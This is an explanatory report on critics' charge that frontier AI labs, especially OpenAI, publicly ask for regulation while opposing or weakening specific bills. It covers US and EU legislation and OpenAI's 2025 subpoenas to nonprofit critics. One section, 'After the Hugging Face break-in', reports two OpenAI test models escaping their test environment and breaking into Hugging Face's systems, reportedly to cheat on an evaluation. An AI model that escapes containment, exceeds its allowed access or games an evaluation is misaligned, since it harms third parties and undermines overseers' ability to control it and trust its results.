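# Safety advocates' charge that frontier AI labs are hypocritical about regulation

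## What the critics say, who they are, and what would prove them right

Frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models. Their leaders have repeatedly said that governments should regulate AI. Since 2023, some safety advocates and journalists have accused them of hypocrisy, and most of the accusations concern OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The dispute is over legally binding rules. The large labs have all made voluntary safety commitments, but they can drop these at any time.

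The strongest version of the charge is that a company gains trust by asking for regulation, then resists it when it is proposed. A company that asks for rules looks as though it is acting against its own interest, and legislators, reporters and customers give it credit for that. Asking requires no sacrifice, but complying with a law would, so when a legislature proposes a bill, the company opposes it, lobbies to weaken it, or argues that everyone should wait for a better one. It then does the same with the next bill. Each refusal looks reasonable because most bills have real faults, but after some years the company is known for wanting regulation while still having very little to comply with.

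### The Senate testimony and the EU AI Act

The charge goes back to May and June 2023. On 16 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee at a hearing titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that regulation of AI "is essential" and that developers of the most powerful models had to meet safety requirements, including testing the models internally and externally before release and publishing the results. To ensure this, he wrote, the government "should consider" licensing or registration for models above a capability threshold. He also wanted a process for a broad range of experts to keep the standards up to date, and asked policymakers to look at international oversight.

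The spoken proposals were blunter. According to Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI*, Altman called for independent audits and a new agency that would license large models. The written text allowed for either licensing or registration. A licence requirement stops a company from going ahead until an official agrees, while registration may only mean filing a form.

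Five weeks later Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, described documents about the EU's draft AI Act that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and sets strict requirements, such as transparency, traceability and human oversight, for those it classes as "high risk." In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met Commission officials and raised a concern that general-purpose systems would be put in that class by default. The company followed up with a seven-page white paper that September.

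OpenAI got most of what it asked for. It argued that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not in itself high-risk, and the text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 omitted earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. The Parliament instead gave "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, which included preventing illegal content, disclosing copyrighted training material and assessing risks. OpenAI also recommended scrapping an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its output could falsely pass for human work, and the amendment was dropped. It wanted exceptions in education and employment so that tools for drafting exam questions or job descriptions would not be classed as high-risk. An exemption followed, and Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that it "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Perrigo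 reported no outcome for OpenAI's request that providers be allowed to update a system quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first.

This text was the Parliament's position going into negotiations with the member states, though Perrigo called it the final text of the law. The Act did not become law until 2024. So the documents show that OpenAI got its way at one stage, but not that its request was the reason. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to loosen the burden on large providers, and nobody can separate the effect of OpenAI's white paper from that of their lobbying.

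The dates also help OpenAI somewhat. The white paper came two months before ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony, and the company told Perrigo that it had commented at policymakers' request on a draft that had since changed a good deal. OpenAI could add that Altman asked the Senate for rules above a threshold of capability, and that GPT-3 probably fell below any threshold he had in mind. But in the same month as the hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the remark. Leufer also criticized the white paper on grounds unrelated to its date. OpenAI described its own safety measures at length, apparently to argue for lighter treatment, but Leufer said the company refuses when someone proposes making those measures the legal minimum.

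### The critics

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who wrote *Obsolete* (2026), a book about the AI industry, made this charge in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024), writing that the companies "want regulation, of course, but just not this regulation". The article is about SB 1047, a California safety and liability bill. Lovely criticizes the whole industry but distinguishes between companies. Google and Meta openly opposed the bill. OpenAI took no public position at first, then spoke against it. Anthropic offered to support the bill if it was changed extensively, which disappointed some safety groups.

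Lovely also pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. A lab can stay quiet about a bill, or sound friendly towards it, while its trade group opposes it, so a lab's own statements are not enough to test the charge of hypocrisy.

Encode, an advocacy group that Sneha Revanur founded as Encode Justice, co-sponsored SB 1047. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, previously worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Senate Judiciary Committee. Encode describes him as a central figure behind SB 53, California's 2025 AI safety law. The group has also challenged OpenAI's plans to restructure its nonprofit, and it campaigns against preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Calvin does give credit when a position changes. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*,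 he is "pleasantly surprised" that OpenAI has endorsed an Illinois approach that requires independent third-party audits of developers' safety practices.

The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit led by Tyler Johnston, compares what AI companies do with what they have promised. It says its work includes countering "corporate propaganda". In February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, it claimed that OpenAI broke its own safety commitments, which SB 53 had made legally binding, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The allegation concerns compliance with an existing law, and it would be serious even if OpenAI had never opposed a bill.

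The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, and its language is the harshest of the four. Its director, Sacha Haworth, said in the group's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that OpenAI "loves to virtue signal" and urged lawmakers to treat it as warily as other big technology firms. The group has since attacked OpenAI's lobbying and legal pressure on critics in *Big Tech Buying Influence, Threatening Nonprofits, and … Summoning the Antichrist?*. It has also attacked the election spending of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

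All of these critics have a stake in the argument. Encode sponsors bills that the labs oppose, and watchdogs exist to find fault. That is a reason to rely on documents where they exist, and the two watchdogs have collected many.

### "The OpenAI Files"

On 18 June 2025 the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a website that gathers concerns about how OpenAI is run. Johnston had collected public information about the company for about a year and spent a month on the report, according to Field, who covered its release for The Verge. The report is about 10,000 words long. The Tech Oversight Project said it had over 200 sources, with testimony from dozens of former employees. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, noted that the press had already published much of the material, so the report's value lies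 in bringing it together. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

The findings are grouped under restructuring, the chief executive's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. On restructuring, the two groups object that OpenAI planned to remove a cap that limited investors' returns to 100 times their stake, and to weaken the nonprofit's authority over the business. The section on Altman, the chief executive, covers his candour with the board and attempts to remove him from earlier posts. In *The OpenAI Files*, Filonov highlights the safety complaints, including shortened testing before product launches and exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. The section on conflicts of interest covers investments by Altman and the directors in firms that do business with OpenAI.

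Most of this concerns governance, leadership and restructuring. None of the summary findings is about regulation or lobbying, and the groups' proposed reforms are mainly changes that OpenAI could make to itself. The contrast between OpenAI's public support for rules and its work on the EU AI Act appears further down in the collection, as one item among many. The rest is indirect evidence for the charge. It contrasts OpenAI's 2019 statement that it was committed to its mission "legally and personally" with its December 2024 plan for a company that would balance that mission against shareholders' interests. Someone who finds this persuasive has some reason to discount OpenAI's other promises, but a company can break a promise to uphold its founders' ideals and still want Congress to license its models.

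The two groups say in a statement on the site that they received no funding or help from Elon Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI. They do not name their donors in the statement.

### Three claims in one word

The charge of hypocrisy combines three claims that need different evidence. The mildest is that a company's words and actions conflict. Anyone can check this in the public record by looking for a statement supporting a kind of rule and an action opposing that kind of rule, close together in time. The EU documents provide some of this evidence. The company can answer by showing that the bill differed in an important way from what it had endorsed, or that it offered a workable amendment and supported the bill once legislators adopted the amendment. A company that objects to a faulty clause isn't contradicting itself, but one that objects to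 a legal duty to do what it already claims to do comes much closer.

A harsher claim is that OpenAI never meant its calls for regulation. A list of its positions on bills cannot establish this, because people change their minds and executives disagree with one another. Fortune (2025) reported that when Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI down. A critic may take this as the view he held all along, but it could equally be a new view, expressed at a hearing about competition with China. Internal messages or testimony from people in the room would support the claim if they showed that executives asked for rules while planning to stop them. The EU documents record only that OpenAI asked officials for lighter treatment.

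Evidence against insincerity would be a company giving up something, such as money or political favours, to support a binding rule before public pressure left it little choice. A stated reason for a change of mind is also some evidence. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company had reconsidered some California bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. That reason explains the company's new position but doesn't show that its old one was right.

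Other critics accept that OpenAI may be sincere but claim that it backs only rules that suit its business. Tech Policy Press asked whether the company's auditing proposals were meant to create a "regulatory moat", meaning requirements that only rich incumbents can meet. An expert quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) raised a similar worry, that tougher rules might hinder OpenAI's competitors.

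This claim is hard to disprove, because critics can treat OpenAI's opposition to a rule as avoiding a burden and its support as burdening others. Tech Policy Press even found it convenient for OpenAI that weaker systems would escape the strictest controls, although exempting smaller developers removes a barrier for them. For a test to be worthwhile, critics would have to specify in advance which rules would hurt OpenAI more than its rivals. The claim would then be supported if OpenAI repeatedly endorsed rules that mainly burdened competitors and opposed rules that mainly burdened itself. Endorsing real liability, or an official power to block a release, would count heavily against the claim, provided the endorsement came early enough to affect the vote. Self-interest is also a weaker accusation than it sounds, since a rule that benefits OpenAI can still be a good one.

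### The preference for federal rules

OpenAI's main defence is that a company can want federal rules and still oppose bad or conflicting state bills. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, made this argument about California's SB 1047 in August 2024, when he said he preferred federal policy to "a patchwork of state laws" (*OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress*). A year later OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that some of the 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures could slow innovation without making anyone safer.

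The argument for federal rather than state regulation has considerable merit. A lab sells the same model in every state, and some of the gravest risks concern national security, which is a federal responsibility. Even Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, told Lovely he would prefer "one strong federal law".

Wiener did not expect to get one, however, and critics reply that a preference for some better future bill can never be tested. Any real bill has faults that an imaginary one lacks, they argue, so the comparison always favours waiting. Lovely observed that trade groups were telling California to wait for federal standards while Republicans were promising to block meaningful federal legislation and reverse the executive order that was supposed to produce those standards. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI Action Plan, and Nguyen concluded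 in *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?* that the company wanted freedom from state laws. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a newsletter essay critical of OpenAI, argues that sincere support for federal regulation would have meant campaigning loudly for a federal law with SB 53's main elements: public safety protocols, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It says OpenAI instead set out no coherent principles for such a law and put no significant lobbying resources behind a federal safety bill.

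That suggests a fair test of the defence. A company that really prefers federal rules can say which provisions it would accept, put money and effort behind a bill that contains them, and leave state laws standing until Congress passes it. It can also show where the state bills conflict, but this has become harder to do on frontier safety. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts share core priorities, though they don't fully agree.

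OpenAI has moved closer to meeting this test in 2026. Its policy agenda now supports preempting state frontier-safety laws "with a comprehensive federal framework in place". Lehane wants Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements before it adjourns, and says states should keep legislating until it passes them. He adds that "we cannot let the perfect become the enemy of the good", much the same argument that SB 1047's supporters made to OpenAI in 2024.

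## Public statements set against positions on each US bill

Until May 2026, OpenAI opposed or tried to soften the main state bills that would have placed safety duties on frontier labs. It then endorsed an Illinois bill that required audits, and by September it was asking California and Congress for more rules. The timing of an endorsement matters a lot, because a company gives up very little by endorsing a bill after the legislature has voted.

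| Bill | Main requirements | OpenAI before passage | OpenAI afterwards | Stage of any endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024; vetoed) | Safety testing, ability to shut models down, reasonable care against catastrophe | Opposed it | Named it to the White House as the kind of law to preempt | None |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Lobbied against it and sought another route to compliance | Backed it, then asked for stricter rules | After the governor signed |
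| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Safety plans and incident reports | Pressed the governor to match California's law, according to Encode's Nathan Calvin | Lists it among laws it has supported | OpenAI's posts give no date |
| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | Published safety plan, in return for a liability shield | Supported it in April, disowned the shield in May | Not applicable | While the bill was pending |
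| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Safety framework, incident reports, annual independent audits | Endorsed it in mid-May | Holds it up as a model for other states | About two weeks before the House vote |
| SB 813, AB 1405, SB 1119, AB 1864 (California, 2026) | Rules on AI assessors, AI auditors, children's chatbots and gene synthesis | Had declined to endorse some of them | Endorsed all four on 9 September | After the legislature's vote |
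| FRONTIER Act (Congress, 2026) | Audits, incident reports and risk assessments at the largest developers | Supports parts, including audits | No House vote by mid-September | While the bill was pending |

### California and New York, 2024 and 2025

SB 1047 resembled the federal rules that Altman had described to the Senate a year earlier. It covered only companies that spent more than $100 million and used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. Fortune (2024) reported that these companies would have had to test and monitor those models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create weapons of mass destruction. According to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*, they would also have had to be able to shut their systems down and take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe, or face lawsuits and civil penalties.

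OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August to its author, Scott Wiener. The company supported "the intent behind some of its provisions" but argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were a matter for federal agencies. It also repeated a congresswoman's warning that companies might leave California or withhold their models there. Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His claim is largely accurate. OpenAI objected to California's attorney general and a new state board enforcing the safety protocols, but found no fault with the protocols themselves and proposed no amendment. It therefore cannot attribute its opposition to a badly drafted clause, and its case rests almost entirely on a preference for federal law.

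OpenAI cited three federal bills it had endorsed as evidence of that preference. It said that one gave congressional backing to the new US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to AI research resources, and the third supported AI education. As described, none would require a lab to test a model or report an accident. Two days after the company's letter, former employees made the hypocrisy charge in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), writing that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September.

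OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House undermines the federal defence more than the SB 1047 letter does, because a company that objected only to states making the rules would have asked Congress to make them. Lehane (2025) instead proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Participants would get liability protections, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security, with SB 1047 given as an example. The submission did list, among OpenAI's principles, that developers should follow "common-sense technical standards" and be held accountable when they don't. But the preemption proposal would have removed state duties without replacing them with compulsory federal ones.

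Five months later the California legislature was considering SB 53, which was narrower than SB 1047 and centered on disclosure. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom that does not name SB 53, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat some developers as compliant with state requirements. A developer would qualify by signing a parallel framework such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or by entering a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for national security risks. OpenAI had just announced that it would do the first and had already committed to the second.

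*The Safe Harbor Trap* calls this "regulatory arbitrage", the use of one set of rules to escape another. The weakness in Lehane's wording is that a company would satisfy California's requirements by signing, whether or not it then complied, and California would have had no means of its own to enforce the code. A testing agreement with CAISI is voluntary, and it doesn't protect whistleblowers or let the public read a lab's safety plan. Lehane had a fair point that federal testers can see sensitive information and have national security expertise that a state lacks. That is a good reason to add federal testing, but it doesn't replace the disclosure required by SB 53.

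Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). OpenAI backed the law only after that, Constantin recounts in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026).

It is harder to establish whether OpenAI weakened these laws than whether it opposed them. Calvin told Politico that the company consistently worked to weaken both California bills, and that it weakened the RAISE Act by pressing New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to align it with California's law. Calvin was on the other side of those negotiations, but Lehane's account to Politico was compatible with his. Lehane said OpenAI's lobbyists had particular success in shaping the California and New York laws through the governors. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered his decisions.

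The clearest loss was in New York. Legislators removed the original RAISE Act's requirement for third-party audits because of industry opposition, according to a Transformer report reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). The report does not single out OpenAI.

### Illinois

In April 2026 OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that the bill would have exempted a frontier developer from liability if its AI killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or did over $1 billion of property damage, unless the developer had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The exemption extended to harm involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The developer had to have a public safety plan, but the bill contained no way to enforce this. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators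 on AI liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, another law professor, said the law usually ignores the state of mind of whoever causes harm through highly dangerous activities.

OpenAI retreated within a month. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the "liability safe harbor". She said OpenAI had testified for SB 3444 because the bill helped to align state and national standards, and that it had been "silent" on the safe harbor, which some people mistook for approval. This explanation is possible but weak, because OpenAI had told Wired in April that it supported the bill's approach, and without the safe harbor the bill contained little more than a plan that nobody could enforce.

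OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in the same week as the testimony, and this is the best evidence in its favour. The bill follows the California and New York laws and adds annual audits by independent third parties. The audits begin in January 2028, and the bill sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns. Latham & Watkins notes that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but these are small sums for the companies concerned.

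OpenAI took a public position before the outcome was settled. The House passed the bill on 27 May (Perlo, 2026, *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). Industry trade groups opposed it, according to da Costa's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. Calvin told Politico he would have expected OpenAI to push for a copy of the New York and California laws without audits, and he thought Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset".

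OpenAI's endorsement probably did not decide the vote. Anthropic had backed an earlier version of the bill in April, and the House vote was unanimous. Lehane told Politico that regulation had always been coming in Democratic states like these, and that the only question was "what kind". OpenAI may therefore have supported the bill because it expected the bill to pass anyway. Still, OpenAI accepted the audit requirement, the part that a reluctant company would have fought and that the industry had successfully fought in New York.

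SB 315 also fits the strategy Lehane calls reverse federalism, which is to get several large states to pass matching laws that Congress can later adopt. He told Politico that he modelled it on the tech industry's work on data privacy, where lobbyists secured near-identical state laws while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they stopped people from suing over violations. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time.

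Matching laws can hold standards down as well as spread them. In July, Lehane (2026) named three core elements in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*: a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. He warned that provisions beyond these risked "policy creep", and said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. By late August the emphasis had changed, and OpenAI wrote that harmonization "does not mean freezing safety requirements in place", in a statement quoted in CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy*.

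### After the Hugging Face break-in

An incident in late July explains much of that change. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the incident, though Constantin reported that SB 53's reporting rules did not require it to.

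On 21 August OpenAI asked California to close that gap. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information, and it asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major lab to seek changes to the law. The new duty would have applied to exactly what OpenAI had just done, although the request followed an embarrassment and OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly. Complying would also burden the company, which said its own tighter controls had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

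OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. The dispute is about the wording of a document that OpenAI wrote, and a law that enforces companies' own promises leaves them considerable freedom in drafting those promises.

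In his 9 September post asking Congress for mandatory rules, Lehane also endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature. He described them as on their way to Newsom, but The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported that Newsom had signed two of them the previous day, so the endorsement came too late to affect those two.

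The four bills also apply to different groups. AB 1864 makes gene-synthesis companies and makers of synthesis equipment follow federal screening standards. AB 1405 regulates AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a process for designating organizations qualified to assess AI risks. As Lehane describes them, only SB 1119 puts duties directly on a company like OpenAI. It requires age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use.

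OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119 on 28 August, somewhat earlier than the other endorsements. The bill would bind OpenAI, but on terms the company found comfortable. OpenAI said that its product for teenagers already put the bill's automatic protections into practice. It also welcomed limits on targeted advertising to young people and praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory", a feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations.

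### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that grow with the size of the developer, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), the sponsors drew the bill from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a draft Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have preempted state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

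On 15 September Lehane told a roundtable in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. OpenAI gave its support while the bill was still open to change, which counts in its favour. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam had pushed for a committee session in September and, after the Hugging Face incident, wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But by 17 September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

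OpenAI has fully endorsed federal bills before, but none that put safety duties on frontier labs. The three it named in 2024 supported institutions, research and education. The Kids Online Safety Act, which Politico reported it had endorsed in 2026, sets requirements for social media platforms. OpenAI says it prefers federal law, but it has fully endorsed state safety laws and only partly endorsed the federal FRONTIER Act. It may have good reasons to hold back while the text can still change. But Lehane had written six days earlier that OpenAI should support serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed", and fully endorsing the bill would be an obvious way to do that.

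### Do the rules protect incumbents?

The Next Web argues that well-funded labs already do everything on OpenAI's September list. If Congress wrote the list into law, a large company could comply easily, while a smaller one would have to "build a department". But the law would also stop large labs from dropping those safeguards. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI-control company AI Squared, raised a similar worry about the August request but told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the protections might be needed anyway.

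OpenAI replies that the rules should bind only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, not startups. The thresholds mostly support this reply. SB 53's safety-framework requirement applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a new company can grow very large before it has to comply. The objection that regulation burdens smaller companies is stronger for a lab that has just crossed the threshold with a fraction of OpenAI's income. OpenAI raised a similar concern when lobbying California in 2025, warning that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb compliance costs. That was a weak objection to a bill aimed at large developers, and it is about as weak when critics use it against OpenAI.

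### Other labs

Anthropic fits the charge less well than OpenAI. In July 2024 it asked for changes to SB 1047, including the removal of penalties for conduct that had not yet caused harm. Legislators adopted many of the changes, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. He did not fully endorse the bill, and the changes weakened it. But Anthropic said which clauses it objected to and moved towards support when legislators changed them, whereas OpenAI's letter to Wiener proposed no amendments.

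Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature's final vote. Amodei had publicly opposed a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws. Munis reported that Anthropic opposed Illinois's SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The incumbent-advantage argument applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI, since Anthropic is also large enough to absorb the costs of the laws it supports.

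Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 openly. The more familiar pattern, endorsing regulation in general while opposing a specific bill, appears in the lobbying of business groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, urged Newsom to veto the bill in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). It affirmed "an important and appropriate role for government regulation of AI" and then called the bill's requirements premature. Because the Chamber speaks for many members, its letter cannot show what any one lab wanted.

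## OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas to Encode, the Midas Project and other critics

In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode, which was campaigning for the bill, and on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. It also subpoenaed the Midas Project and several other nonprofits. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk or another competitor was behind its critics. Calvin said the company was using a lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

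### Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's counterclaims

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, left its board in 2018 and later started a rival company, xAI. He sued OpenAI in February 2024 and withdrew the case that June. Two months later he filed a broader one in federal court, accusing OpenAI's leaders of turning a charity into a business. In November 2024 he asked the court to halt several of OpenAI's activities, including its plan to restructure its for-profit arm as a company that would balance OpenAI's mission against shareholders' interests.

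Encode submitted an amicus brief that December, an argument to the court from someone outside the lawsuit. Its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) backed only Musk's request to block the restructuring, arguing that the nonprofit had a legal duty to put safety first and that the new company's directors would not. Encode (2024) also published supporting statements from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, denied Musk's whole request in March 2025.

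By then Musk and a group of investors had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. That April OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims accusing Musk of a harassment campaign that included press attacks, baseless legal claims and a "sham bid". It alleged that one investor had hinted that the bid was really meant to get "discovery", the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain documents. In August the judge ruled that Musk had to face these claims, Malay Mail (2025) reported.

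The counterclaims gave OpenAI a legal reason to look for evidence about Musk, including from outsiders. In a US federal case, a party's lawyers can issue a subpoena without asking a judge first. The recipient can object, and the lawyers must then negotiate, give up or ask a court to enforce it. Meta objected when OpenAI sought its documents about the bid. It told the court that it had not joined the bid and that OpenAI should ask the companies that had, according to Fortune (2025). A small nonprofit can also object, but it will probably have to pay a lawyer.

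### How the subpoenas became public

Encode had three full-time employees. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) recounts that OpenAI addressed one subpoena to Encode and another to Calvin personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

The San Francisco Standard reported in September that OpenAI wanted documents about Musk's role in founding Encode and any communications with Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into the bid. Calvin said there were none. Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, said the company's critics continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funding. She wanted to know whether their backers owned stakes in OpenAI's competitors, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

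Calvin did not describe the other demands until 10 October, 11 days after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. He then wrote on X that OpenAI had asked for his private messages about the bill, including those with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He said he had waited because he did not want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). He also objected to a recent post in which Lehane said the company had "worked to improve" SB 53.

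Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, answered that someone had come to his door in Oklahoma with a subpoena and that his organization had received one too. He said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have replied "man I wish". Instead, he wrote, the company had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organization and former employee the group had talked to about the restructuring.

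Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* that NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that received subpoenas, including Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the campaign group Eko and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that at least one insurer cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

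### What OpenAI asked for

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the list of document requests, saying that people could judge what the subpoena was really about. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of the company, transcribed all nine requests in *OpenAI #15*.

| Subject | Documents OpenAI wanted from Encode and Calvin | Confined to Musk, his alleged allies or a bid for OpenAI? |
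|---|---|---|
| Encode's founding | Anything on Musk's involvement | Yes |
| Encode's advocacy about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Anything on involvement by Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit | Yes |
| Contacts about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Communications with the same people and groups | Yes |
| Musk's money | Anything on gifts, grants, loans or investments, direct or indirect | Yes |
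| An open letter to OpenAI about its restructuring | Anything on Musk's involvement | Yes |
| Bids for OpenAI | Everything on the February 2025 offer or any other | Yes |
| Encode's funding | Enough to identify every funder, with amounts and dates | No |
| OpenAI's governance | Everything on its structure and any possible change to it | No |
| SB 53 | Everything on the bill or its potential impact on OpenAI, including any involvement by Musk | No |

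Six of the nine requests fit OpenAI's stated purpose. If Musk had secretly paid Encode to attack the restructuring, that could have helped OpenAI prove a coordinated campaign. Some of the six are broad, but a lawyer pursuing the counterclaims could reasonably have wanted the answers.

The other three requests need a further explanation, and the request about funding has the best one. A donor could hide a donation by routing it through an intermediary, so Encode might not know where its money came from. A full list of donors would let OpenAI check, but it would also expose donors with no connection to Musk. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, pointed out that companies have no general legal right to know who funds their critics.

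The governance request is harder to justify because OpenAI already had its own records and stood to gain only its critics' correspondence about the restructuring.

The SB 53 request has the weakest connection to the case. OpenAI's summary of Musk's alleged campaign lists press attacks, social media posts, a demand for records, legal claims and the bid, but no legislation. The request mentions Musk only after the word "including", so it also covers messages about the bill that have nothing to do with him. Encode would have had many such messages because it was working to pass the bill.

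Johnston's subpoena asked for all the Midas Project's funding sources, all documents on OpenAI's governance and anything about potential investment in OpenAI by a for-profit company. As Kwon pointed out, it did not mention SB 53. Page said OpenAI asked LASST about two other California bills, SB 1047 and AB 501.

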